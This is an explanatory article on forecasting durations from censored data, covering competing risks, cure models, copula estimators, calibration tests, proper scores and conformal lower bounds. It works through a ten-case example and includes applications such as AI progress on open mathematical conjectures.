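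Anyone who leaves out failures assumes that the people who failed would otherwise have taken about as long as those who succeeded. That is plausible if they misread an instruction or had a technical fault, but wrong if they ran out of time, because the slowest attempts are then missing. A forecaster who averages only finished cases leaves out the slowest ones in the same way.

Counting a failure as "longer than X hours" assumes that the person would have needed as much additional time as anyone else still working at that point. This is right for someone who reached a time limit. For someone who gave up because they were stuck, it still underestimates how long the task takes, and someone without the necessary skill might never have succeeded.

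Failures are best sorted by cause, since each rule suits some of them. METR could do this, at least in part, because it recorded participants' screens and voices to prevent cheating. Attempts stopped by a time limit or an unrelated fault would count as censored at the time they stopped, and giving up would count as a different kind of ending.

Longer task lengths would also mean longer time horizons for AI systems with the same test results, so in this respect METR's method leans towards understating AI ability. Another error works in the opposite direction. According to the March analysis, the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since the estimates are noisy and the highest ones tend to be too high. Correcting for that could shorten the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Nobody has shown which of the two errors is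 larger.

### When a case can end in another way

A company may abandon a project before completing it, and an applicant may withdraw before getting a decision. Statisticians call these alternative endings competing risks. Rodríguez's teaching notes, *Competing Risks* (2001), give the example of women with an intrauterine device, who may stop using it because of an accidental pregnancy, because the body expels it, or because they have it removed for medical or personal reasons.

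Suppose the owners of cases A and F abandoned them, at 9 and 6 months, and the other four finished cases reached completion. A forecaster interested only in completion might treat A and F as censored. The estimated mean time to completion is then 80/4 = 20 months, and the fitted curve implies that every case eventually reaches completion, even though A and F never will.

The figure of 20 months is an estimate of how long completion would take if nobody could abandon a case. It is right only if the abandoned cases would have reached completion at the same rate as the others, an assumption that Tsiatis showed cannot be tested.

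To forecast what will actually happen, the forecaster estimates a hazard for each kind of ending from the same exposure. Here the completion hazard is 4/80 = 0.05 per month and the abandonment hazard is 2/80 = 0.025. The chance that a new case reaches completion by time t is

∫₀ᵗ S(u) × h_c(u) du,

where h_c is the completion hazard and S(u) is the probability that neither ending has happened by u. With constant hazards this equals

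[0.05/0.075] × [1 − exp(−0.075t)].

| Chance that a new case reaches completion | Abandonment treated as censoring | Two kinds of ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 12 months | 45% | 40% |
| Within 24 months | 70% | 56% |
| Eventually | 100% | 67% |

A version that doesn't assume constant hazards follows the Kaplan–Meier steps. At each completion, the forecaster multiplies the share of cases still open just before it by the fraction that completed at that age, and adds the result to a running total. By 11 months the total is 46%, whereas treating A and F as censored gives 54%.

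Both versions use only the observed rates of each ending, so neither requires an assumption about what would have happened to the abandoned cases. Both still require the running cases to be typical of cases their age.

The mistake is easy to detect if the forecaster calculates the chance of each ending separately, treating the other as censored. In this example, the chances of completion and abandonment within 24 months come out at 70% and 45%, which add up to 115%. The correct figures are 56% and 28%, with 17% of cases still open. Many databases give every closed case the same status, which hides the problem, so it's worth checking what "closed" includes before fitting a model.

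### When some cases never end

Some cases have no ending ahead of them, such as a patient whom treatment has cured or a file that everyone has forgotten. Medical statisticians use *cure models* for this. If a share p of cases will end eventually, the survival function is

S(t) = 1 − p + p × S_U(t),

where S_U is the survival function of the cases that will end. It falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at 1 − p. A finished case contributes p × f_U(t) to the likelihood, where f_U is the matching density, and a running case contributes 1 − p + p × S_U(age).

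The Kaplan–Meier curve for the ten cases is flat at 0.29 from month 11 onwards. That could mean that 29% of cases never end, or only that E and B are slow. As Torrini, Amico and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models*, explain, cases that never end are always censored, so nobody can tell them apart from slow ones in advance. Four fits to the table show how little the durations can settle:

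| Model | Share that never ends | Log-likelihood | Share lasting over 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 0% (assumed) | −21.5 | 7% |
| Exponential | 30% (assumed) | −21.9 | 31% |
| Weibull | 0% (assumed) | −21.2 | 1% |
| Weibull | 29% (estimated) | −20.4 | 29% |

With an exponential distribution, the data are only 1.4 times as probable if every case ends as they are if 30% never do. When the share of cases that never end is free to vary, its estimate is zero under the exponential and 29% under the Weibull. The Weibull can fit the early endings with a steeply rising hazard, under which almost every case that was going to end would have done so by month 18. Its log-likelihood improves by 0.8, which is too little to count as evidence.

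A flat tail is informative when it is long and rests on many cases. Delhelle and colleagues studied 7,518 women diagnosed with ovarian cancer in 2000 or 2001. Their Kaplan–Meier curve also levels off at about 0.3, but the registry's records extend to 2022. For a 63-year-old whose cancer had spread to distant organs and would eventually kill her, the estimated median survival was 27 months, so follow-up lasted nearly ten times as long. In the ten-case table, the flat section covers seven months and contains two cases. Torrini and colleagues write that the share of cases that never end can be estimated without assuming a shape only if observation continues past the longest time that an eventual ending could take. For most projects and disputes, nobody knows how long that is.

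Other information can show more than the durations do about whether a running case will ever finish. Torrini and colleagues analyse a French trial of breathing support after abdominal surgery, in which the event was death or reinsertion of a breathing tube. A patient who goes home from hospital can count as safe from that event, so the likelihood term becomes 1 − p instead of the usual mixture. A project whose owner has gone bankrupt, or a lawsuit with no surviving party, might justify the same treatment.

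Without such information, the forecaster can still calculate the probability that a running case will never end under an assumed share:

(1 − p) / [1 − p + p × S_U(age)].

Assuming 30% of cases never end, the exponential fit gives this probability as 41% for J and 79% for B. These probabilities are no more reliable than the assumed 30%, so a forecast should show them for several shares. It should also give the median duration for cases that do end, but not a mean for all cases, which is infinite if any share never ends.

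### When conditions change with the date

When conditions change over the years, cases that started early differ from those that started late. The Kaplan–Meier curve then combines recent experience at low ages with older experience at high ages. Future conditions may also differ from those in the whole record, in which case even a model that fits the record perfectly will forecast badly.

Mathematical conjectures show how bad. In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people proposed and resolved them, and in 2020 it updated their status. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, estimated a Kaplan–Meier curve from the list and found that an exponential with a half-life of 117 years fitted it closely. The hazard is then ln(2)/117 = 0.59% a year, and the chance that an open conjecture falls within a given decade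 is

1 − 2^(−10/117) = 6%.

Bergal lists several likely biases. People may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Very hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the estimate too long. Recently solved conjectures are also probably easier to remember. The last hundred years of the curve are based on few conjectures.

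What has happened since matters more than any of these biases. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and a website run by Thomas Bloom tracks more than a thousand of them. As late as Christmas 2025, two amateurs thought they had the first solution of an open Erdős problem by an AI working alone, but Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the same pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another one on 4 January 2026, and that nobody found an earlier proof. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

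Estimating a hazard requires the number of problems that remained open as well as the number solved, so famous successes alone are not enough. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, criticize most announcements for leaving out the failures. Three sources from 2026 give both numbers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* tested an AI agent on Erdős problems and on conjectures from the OEIS, an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math*, describe the results OpenAI published on 6 October. Adamczewski and Bloom chose their problems for interest and difficulty and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem.

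| Open problems | Number attempted | Resolved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős problems, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OEIS conjectures, May | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's selection, October | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Hard Erdős problems open in August, best system | 68 | 2 | 3% |

(The OpenAI release contained 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions. Most of the others solved special cases.)

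OpenAI's model therefore resolved about the same share of its problems in one release as Bergal's curve implies for a decade. The two sets of problems differ, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the hazard for famous conjectures has risen, but it does show that 6% per decade is no longer a sensible forecast. Extrapolating the new rate would also be risky. Each model solves the problems it can and leaves the harder ones, so the remaining problems have a lower hazard until a better model arrives.

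To let the hazard vary by date, write it as the product of a part that depends on age and a part that depends on the calendar:

h(t, d) = h₀(t) × g(d),

where t is the case's age, d is the date and g(d) is 1 in the reference period. If h₀ is constant, estimation only requires splitting the exposure by date. In the ten-case table, two cases ended during the first ten months, in 30 months of exposure, and four ended during the next ten, in 50 months. The estimated hazards are 0.067 and 0.080 per month, and the log-likelihood improves by only 0.02, so the table shows no sign of change.

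The forecaster also has to choose a future value for g. With Bergal's estimate as the reference, the chance that an open conjecture is resolved in the next decade is 1 − exp(−0.059 × g). That is 6% if g is 1, 16% if g is 3 and 45% if g is 10. If g were 10, the share of problems resolved each year would equal the share that OpenAI resolved in October.

AI Impacts' list could supply a better estimate. Someone could check the current status of every conjecture on it that was open in 2020, then divide the number resolved in each year by the number still open. The list is older than the AI results, so nobody could have added a conjecture because an AI had just solved it.

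### How far the ten-case estimate could move

Since the data can't show whether the running cases are typical, the forecaster should calculate how much it would matter if they weren't. Multiply the estimated hazard by a factor k for the four running cases from the cut-off onwards. Each of them then lasts another 13.3/k months on average, and the average final duration of all ten cases is

(80 + 4 × 13.3/k)/10 = 8 + 5.3/k months.

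| Future hazard of the running cases | Average time remaining (months) | Average final duration of the ten cases (months) | 90% bound on B's remaining time (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double the estimate (k = 2) | 6.7 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| Equal to the estimate (k = 1) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 30.7 |
| Half the estimate (k = ½) | 26.7 | 18.7 | 61.4 |

The average can't fall below 8 months but has no upper limit, so the forecast can miss by more if the running cases are slower than assumed than if they are faster. Working backwards from a decision is often more useful. A budget that covers an average of 16 months per case is too small if k is below two thirds. People who know the cases can then judge whether the running ones could plausibly end at less than two thirds of the estimated rate.

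The forecast for a new case depends on why the running cases are slow. If they are a difficult type that makes up four in ten cases, and new cases arrive in the same mixture, 18.7 months is also a reasonable mean for a new case. If the office has just lost half its staff, every new case has the lower hazard from its first day, and the mean is 26.7 months.

### Bounds without an assumption about censoring

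*Peterson bounds*, which make no assumption about why observation stopped, give the widest defensible range. The share of cases that end by time t must be between the share observed to end by then and the share whose observation stopped by then for any reason. In the ten-case table, six cases ended within 12 months, and J and H were censored before that age. The share lasting longer than 12 months is therefore between 20%, if J and H both ended soon after the cut-off, and 40%, if both lasted past 12 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 29%. At 18 months the bounds widen to 0% and 40%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to these bounds.

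No method can narrow these bounds at a single age without further assumptions. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) assumes a formula that links case features to the probability of lasting beyond a chosen time. It then keeps every set of coefficients that satisfies the Peterson bounds for all kinds of case at once. This gives a range for the effect of each feature, such as a patient's age, without assuming anything about why cases are censored. But the formula has to be right, and the ranges are useful only if they are narrow.

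### Copulas

A *copula* is a function that joins two distributions, here those of the duration and the time to dropout, into a joint one. The strength of the relation is usually given as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two are unrelated. If the forecaster chooses a copula and a value of tau, the *copula-graphic estimator* gives a survival curve without assuming a shape for the durations. Lillelund and colleagues give the formula, which for one end at a time is

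S(t) = φ⁻¹( sum of [φ((n − 1)/N) − φ(n/N)] over all ends up to t ).

Here N is the number of cases, n is the number under observation just before each case ends, and φ is a function that depends on the copula. Setting φ(u) = −ln(u), which means independence, gives the Kaplan–Meier curve.

Suppose B, E, H and J had dropped out of the records instead of reaching a cut-off date. With the Frank copula, a common choice that allows both positive and negative dependence, the estimated share lasting over 12 months is 22% for a tau of 0.5, 29% for 0 and 37% for −0.5. A positive tau means that cases that dropped out early would also have ended early, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high. All three values necessarily lie within the Peterson bounds.

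Several recent methods estimate tau from the data instead of assuming it. This doesn't contradict Tsiatis, because these methods assume particular shapes for both distributions and a particular family of copula. Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026), in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter*, found that maximum likelihood can estimate tau badly. In one simulation where the times were unrelated, it gave a tau of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.89 that excluded the true value of 0. Their method, which matches averages and variances, gave 0.005.

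They then applied it to 1,054 patients in an HIV trial, of whom 284 had the outcome of interest, 381 withdrew and 389 reached the end of the study. The estimated tau was 0.31, so a survival curve that assumes independence would be too optimistic. But this single tau is hard to interpret because they combined the withdrawals with the patients who reached the end of the study, and a scheduled end has no obvious connection with a patient's health.

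Delhelle and colleagues avoid this by giving the two kinds of censoring separate likelihood terms, and their model also allows for some cases never ending. Of the women with ovarian cancer, 4,636 died of it, 1,624 died of something else and 1,258 were alive at the end of follow-up. They treated deaths from other causes as possibly dependent censoring and estimated a tau of 0.45. For 63-year-old patients with distant-stage cancer, median survival among those not cured was 1.25 months (about 4%) shorter than when they assumed independence.

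The likelihood strongly favoured dependence over independence in that comparison, but only among models with Weibull, gamma or lognormal distributions. By Tsiatis's theorem, an independent model with unrestricted curves could have matched the observed frequencies just as well. The method's estimates were also too low in the simulation where the strength of dependence varied between patients. The estimated tau for a typical patient was about 0.54, when the true value was 0.82, and the estimated share of patients who would eventually have the event was 54%, when the true share was 68%.

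These simulations used 500 or 1,000 cases each. Estimating tau from ten cases, or even a hundred, would add noise to the forecast and make it look more precise than it is. A forecaster with so few cases should instead choose two or three values of tau that people familiar with the cases find plausible, and show the forecast under each.

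## Checking calibration while some outcomes are unknown

By month 26 the forecaster will know whether case B finished within six months of the cut-off, but one outcome is almost no evidence about calibration. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, and at any date some of them will not have an outcome yet.

Suppose the forecaster gave each of the ten cases, on the day it started, a 59% chance of ending within 12 months, based on an exponential distribution with a mean of 13.3 months. By month 20, the outcomes of eight forecasts are known. Six cases ended within 12 months, and E and B were still running at 12 months. Six out of eight is 75%, so the forecasts look too low.

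But G and I are among the eight only because they ended early. G started in month 10, so its 12 months aren't up until month 22. If it had still been running at the cut-off, its outcome would be unknown, like those of H and J. In the 12-month-old cohort used earlier (cases A to F), four of the six (67%) ended in time.

With ten cases, the difference between 75% and 67% could be luck, but the bias would remain with ten thousand cases. If cases start evenly over 20 months and the true mean is 13.3 months, a forecaster who correctly forecasts a 59% chance of "yes" will find that 73% of the known outcomes are "yes".

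### The surprisingly-early bias

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrates the effect by simulating a perfect forecaster. The simulation has 100,000 independent events, each with a normally distributed date and a randomly chosen deadline. The forecaster knows every distribution and states the true probability that each event will happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked these forecasts at ten evenly spaced dates, each time using only the events that had already happened or whose deadline had passed. At the first nine dates, these events had happened more often than forecast, so the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the tenth date, when every deadline had passed.

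Lehmann then looked for the bias on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. The data consisted of 435,259 yes-or-no forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events, all with a known outcome by August 2024. Only 35 of the events had a scheduled date after August 2024. One was the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which happened in 2021. For the same forecast probability, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often when those 35 were included.

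All 35 had happened, so the direction of the shift was never in doubt. Its size is more surprising. If every event counted equally, 35 out of 2,018 could raise the overall frequency by at most 1.7 points. A site with more long-range questions would have a larger share of such events, and Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record. (The direction depends on the wording. "Will the treaty still be in force in 2030?" can have an early answer only if the answer is no, which makes forecasts look too high.)

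The remedy is to keep a forecast only if its scheduled date had passed when the data were collected, whether or not the event happened early. This means discarding some known outcomes, such as those of G and I, and sometimes waiting a very long time. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was under 10%. This can't yet be counted as a failure of the forecasts, because most of the areas without an earthquake could still have one before the forecast period ends in 2038.

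An evaluator who does not want to wait 30 years could assume that the yearly risk is constant, which converts a 10% probability over 30 years into 3.8% over the first 11. The check then tests that assumption as well as the forecast. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a distribution over time from the start. A fitted survival function provides such a distribution, so a duration forecast can be scored up to the present without waiting for the last case to end.

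### Back-testing from a frozen date

A forecaster with old records doesn't have to wait at all. A *back-test* makes forecasts from the data as they stood on a past date and scores them on what happened next:

1. Choose a past date and delete everything that happened after it. A case that ended later becomes a running case at the age it had then, and a case that started later disappears.
2. Undo later corrections, such as a changed start date, and remove reports that had not yet arrived.
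3. Fit the distribution again from this table alone. The choice between distributions belongs to this step too.
4. Record a forecast for every case over a fixed period.
5. Score all of them at the end of that period, including the cases still running.
6. Repeat from other dates, far enough apart that the scored periods don't overlap.

For the ten-case table, let the frozen date be month 12 and the scoring date month 20. The estimated mean at month 12 was 20 months, as shown earlier. Each of the six cases then running therefore had a 1 − exp(−8/20) = 33% chance of ending by month 20, so 2.0 of them were expected to end. Three (D, F and G) ended. A forecaster who had averaged only A and C, the two cases finished by month 12, would have used a mean of 5.5 months and expected 4.6 of the six to end.

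The first forecast was closer, but six cases are too few to show which forecast is better. If the first were right, three or more cases would end 31% of the time, and if the second were right, three or fewer would end 14% of the time. Even a few hundred cases can be weaker evidence than they seem if they were all running during the same strike or staff shortage, so it is better to check the forecasts at several frozen dates than at one.

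Building a back-test from today's list of closed cases is an easy mistake that invalidates the results. B, E and H are then missing from the month-12 table because they still haven't ended. The estimated mean falls to 12 months, and the three cases in the table that were still running at month 12 each get a 49% chance of ending by month 20. All three do end by then. The forecaster would conclude that the forecast probabilities were far too low, even though the table included only cases that have since ended.

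### Testing the whole distribution

A back-test over one period checks one probability per case. To check the whole distribution, you can convert each finished duration t to F(t) = 1 − S(t), the forecast probability that the case would have ended by then. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of cases end before their forecast 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on, so the values of F are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds even if every case has a different forecast. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) introduces a test of this called *D-calibration*, which sorts the values into ten equal-width bins and uses a chi-square statistic to check whether the bins are equally full.

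For a running case, the forecaster knows only that the final value of F will be above its present one. D-calibration divides the case among the bins where it could still end, in proportion to the probability the forecast gives each of them. With a mean of 13.3 months, a running case aged 7.3 months is at F = 0.42, which leaves a probability of 0.58. The bin from 0.4 to 0.5 gets 0.08/0.58 = 0.14 of the case, and each of the five higher bins gets 0.10/0.58 = 0.17. *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weights to shop sales, where it is unknown how much more customers would have bought after an item sold out.

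Ten cases are too few for ten bins, so this table uses four. The forecast is again the exponential distribution with a mean of 13.3 months.

| Range of F | Observed ends | Share of running cases | Total | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The chi-square statistic is 0.5, far below the 7.8 needed to reject the forecast at the 5% level. The top bin fits almost perfectly, but no case has ended there, so its entire count comes from the forecast being tested.

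This is why heavy censoring makes the test lenient. A case that has only just started adds exactly 0.1 to each of ten bins under any forecast. Suppose 100 finished cases give a statistic of 20. The threshold for ten bins is 16.9, so the test rejects the forecast. Adding 100 cases that started today halves the statistic to 10, and the forecast passes. The paper that introduced the test includes a warning about this weakness. In the ten-case table, even the forecast based on finished cases alone, with a mean of 6 months, passes with a statistic of 6.0.

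Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025), in *A-calibration*, avoid filling in the missing ends. They count only observed ends in each bin and compare them with the number expected from the cases still under observation there. Added over all bins, the expected number is the sum of the cumulative hazards that the cases have lived through. For the ten cases and a mean of 6 months, that is 80/6 = 13.3 ends, when only six have happened. With a single bin, the statistic is 4.0 and the threshold 3.8, so the test rejects the forecast. (With four bins it doesn't, because each bin then holds too few ends. The total is also useless for checking the 13.3-month mean against these ten cases, since exposure divided by ends forces the expected number to equal six.)

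In simulations with 100 or 1,000 cases, up to half of them censored, A-calibration detected wrong forecasts about as often as D-calibration or more often in every setting. D-calibration lost much more of its power as censoring increased. Both tests assume that censoring is independent once the forecast has taken the case features into account.

Passing either test doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives every case the same Kaplan–Meier curve can pass without distinguishing simple cases from difficult ones, so choosing between two forecasts requires a score. *Position* (2025), a paper about how researchers evaluate duration models, adds that D-calibration produces a p-value, which is harder to interpret than an error in months or probabilities.

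### Proper scores

A score is a penalty calculated from a forecast and an outcome, so lower is better. It is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a proper score, forecasters can't expect to gain by reporting something they don't believe.

Scoring only the finished cases is not proper. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products whose lifetimes averaged six months and were the sum of three random parts. One forecaster knew the first two parts and the true distribution of the third. A pessimist also knew the first two parts but assumed the third averaged half its true length. On all the products, the first forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.50 against 0.58. On the 21% that had failed within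 four months, the pessimist had the lower penalty, 0.24 against 0.32. Products that fail early tend to have a short third part, so scoring only those products favors a forecaster who always expects a short one.

Running cases can be scored in several ways. The *censored log score* is minus the logarithm of the case's likelihood term. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the case ended by a chosen horizon and 0 if it did not. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all horizons, and it can stop at a fixed one:

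∫₀^τ (F(s) − [1 if the case ended by s, otherwise 0])² ds,

where τ is the last horizon to count. Here are all three for one finished case, F at 6 months, and one running case, B at 18 months:

| Score (lower is better) | Forecast mean of 13.3 months | Forecast mean of 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Censored log score, F | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| Censored log score, B | 1.35 | 3.00 |
| Brier score at 12 months, F | 0.17 | 0.02 |
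| Brier score at 12 months, B | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CRPS up to 12 months, F | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| CRPS up to 12 months, B | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The 6-month forecast does better on the finished case under every score, and loses by a wider margin on the running one.

B has a Brier score at 12 months because it has passed that age. H and J have not, so their outcomes at that horizon are unknown. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, propose scoring forecasts at a given horizon only on cases that started at least that long before the cut-off. This is the same rule as Lehmann's, and it keeps cases A to F.

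The older solution keeps early finishers and weights each case by one over the probability that it would still have been under observation. The evaluator estimates that probability with a Kaplan–Meier curve that treats cut-offs as ends and ends as cut-offs. In the ten-case table, 87.5% of cases remain observable past month 4 and 70% past month 8. F therefore gets a weight of 1/0.875 = 1.14, B gets 1/0.70 = 1.43, and H and J get zero. The weights of the eight scored cases add up to ten, so those eight represent all ten cases.

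| Cases used for the 12-month Brier score | Forecast mean of 13.3 months | Forecast mean of 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight with a known outcome | 0.212 | 0.201 |
| Only A to F | 0.228 | 0.261 |
| All eight, weighted | 0.219 | 0.227 |

Counting every known outcome equally makes the 6-month forecast look better. Either correction reverses that. (Both forecasts come from these same ten cases, so the figures show how the methods work and aren't evidence about which forecast is right.)

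Weighting can also make a biased model score better, as Kvamme and Borgan found in data from the music-streaming service KKBox. Follow-up of all customers ended on 29 January 2017, and the task was to predict how long each would keep subscribing. They compared a neural network trained with the censored likelihood to one trained, for each horizon, without the customers censored before it. Dropping those customers overstates how many leave, but the second network got the better weighted score at long horizons. Weights that took customers' features into account removed most of its advantage, except at the longest horizons.

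They explain that features can reveal when a customer joined. An accurate model of the weights then predicts which customers could have been observed up to the horizon, so the weights approach one for every known outcome and zero for the rest, which gives the uncorrected score again. That score counts recent customers only if they have already left, so the best forecast for recent customers is that they are certain to leave. Scoring only customers who joined early enough to be observed up to the horizon avoids the problem without weights, provided the evaluator knows how long each customer could have been observed, which a common cut-off date supplies.

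The weights must also not depend on the forecast being scored. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores under four patterns of censoring, each time comparing the true distribution with four wrong ones. When they recalculated the weights from each forecast, the true distribution ranked second under one version of the log score in three of the four patterns, and last under two versions of the Brier score in one pattern. When they based the weights only on the censoring, the true distribution ranked first every time.

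| Score | What a running case contributes | When it is proper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Censored log score | −ln S(age) | Censoring is independent |
| Brier score or CRPS up to a fixed horizon, early starters only | "Not ended" at every horizon it has passed | Every scored case could be observed up to the horizon |
| Weighted Brier score | Nothing if censored before the horizon, otherwise "not ended" with extra weight | Censoring is independent and the weights are right |
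| Any of these on finished cases only | Nothing | Not proper |

Even the proper scores test a forecast only as far as the data reach. If no case has been followed for more than two years, two forecasts that agree up to then get the same score, however much they differ at five. Taggart and colleagues prove that forecasts of medians and other percentiles can be scored properly with a fixed horizon, but forecasts of the mean can't, because the mean depends on what happens after the horizon. For a 90% bound, the penalty is 0.9 for every month the case outlasts the bound and 0.1 for every month it ends earlier, with both the bound and the duration cut off at the horizon.

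The horizon can determine which forecaster scores better. For the simulated products, one forecaster knew two parts of the lifetime but greatly overestimated the third, while another was well calibrated but knew only the first part. When the score stopped at six months, the first forecaster did better (0.38 against 0.44, where lower is better). With a limit of 12 months, the second did better (0.92 against 0.94). A sensible approach is to choose, before looking at the scores, the horizon that matters for the decision.

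When running cases differ from finished ones, the weights are wrong too. In simulations by Lillelund and colleagues, the error of the weighted Brier score grew as the link between duration and dropout strengthened, and it rose fastest once more than about 80% of cases were censored. Their alternative reduced the error by 12% to 16% on average across 12 data sets, but it requires the evaluator to supply a copula.

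### Good ranking, poor calibration

Many duration models are published without a calibration check. They are usually evaluated with the *concordance index*, or C-index, the share of pairs of cases in which the one the model rated more at risk ended first. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Doubling every forecast duration would leave the C-index unchanged, so a model can have an excellent C-index even if every date it forecasts is wrong.

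da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, cite a survey of 92 papers from 2023 to 2025, the overwhelming majority of which reported only the C-index. They then rebuilt three published sets of models, for hard-drive failures, defaults on personal loans and people leaving online communities. All seven models they refitted failed D-calibration. The share of cases in the worst bin was off by between 1.6 and 9.2 percentage points.

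The hard-drive model is the most striking, because its C-index was 0.96. It underestimated failures at all three horizons:

| Horizon | Predicted to fail | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 24 months | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 36 months | 12.4% | 14.6% |

An operator of 1,000 such drives would stock 31 replacements for the first year and need 43. With nearly 18,000 drives in the sample, even a small error produces a tiny p-value, so the D-calibration p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶ makes the failure look much worse than it is.

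These percentages also come from the data used to fit the model, because a version fitted to separate training data did not converge. The error could be larger on new drives. The original study kept every failed drive but only the working drives that were more than seven years old. Leaving out the younger working drives inflates the failure rate, so even a perfectly calibrated fit to this table would predict too many failures in an ordinary fleet.

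For the personal loans, the model with the slightly better C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had a clearly worse time-averaged Brier score (0.55 against 0.48). With only two models, this reversal wasn't statistically significant. In the other two domains, the two measures ranked the models identically. These results are therefore weak evidence that the C-index picks the wrong model, and the stronger objection to relying on it is that it doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. That match isn't needed to decide which drive to inspect first, but it is needed to set a budget or a deadline.

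### Lower bounds without an assumed distribution

*Conformal prediction* builds calibration into the forecast. It sets a bound based on how often similar bounds held for past cases, and its guarantee doesn't depend on assuming the right shape for the distribution.

The simplest lower bound on a new case's duration needs no model. If ten earlier cases and the new one come from the same process, each of the 11 is equally likely to have the shortest duration. The new case therefore has a 10/11 (91%) chance of outlasting the shortest of the other ten. In the ten-case table, the shortest duration is C's 2 months, because every running case has already lasted at least 4. So 2 months is a 91% lower bound for a new case, whether the hazard rises, falls or stays level.

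With case features, the forecaster can give each case its own bound. Si and Qiu (2025), in *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data*, proceed as follows:

1. Split the past cases into two groups. Use the first to fit a model of durations and a model of when observation stops.
2. For each case in the second group, take a low percentile of its forecast duration as a trial bound.
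3. Estimate how often durations in the second group exceed their trial bounds, using both models to correct for censoring.
4. Raise the percentile as far as possible while the lower confidence limit for that frequency stays at or above the target, such as 90%.

The confidence limit in the last step is meant to give a stronger guarantee than the simple example does. The 91% in that example is an average over all the tables the forecaster might have had, and the coverage for a particular table can be much lower. Up to 11% of ten-case tables (0.8¹⁰) would give a bound that holds less than 80% of the time. Si and Qiu want, say, 95% confidence that the bound from the forecaster's own data holds at least 90% of the time. The simple method would need 29 cases for that, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

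Their guarantee is approximate and improves with the number of cases. It assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, that censoring is independent given the features, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed as far as its bound. The stronger version requires both models to be accurate, while the average version requires only one of them to be, a property called double robustness. Earlier conformal methods by Candès and colleagues and by Gui and colleagues required the available time for every case, including finished ones. These times are known when all cases share a cut-off date, but not in a study with dropouts.

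Neither guarantee holds separately for each kind of case. A 90% bound could hold for 99% of simple cases and 70% of difficult ones, so anyone planning around difficult cases should check the coverage for those cases separately.

These methods produce lower bounds, which suit someone deciding how long a machine part can safely stay in service. Running cases make an upper bound much harder to provide. By the same argument, a new case has a 91% chance of ending sooner than the longest of the ten. But the longest will be B, E or another of the running cases, and nobody knows yet how long it will last.
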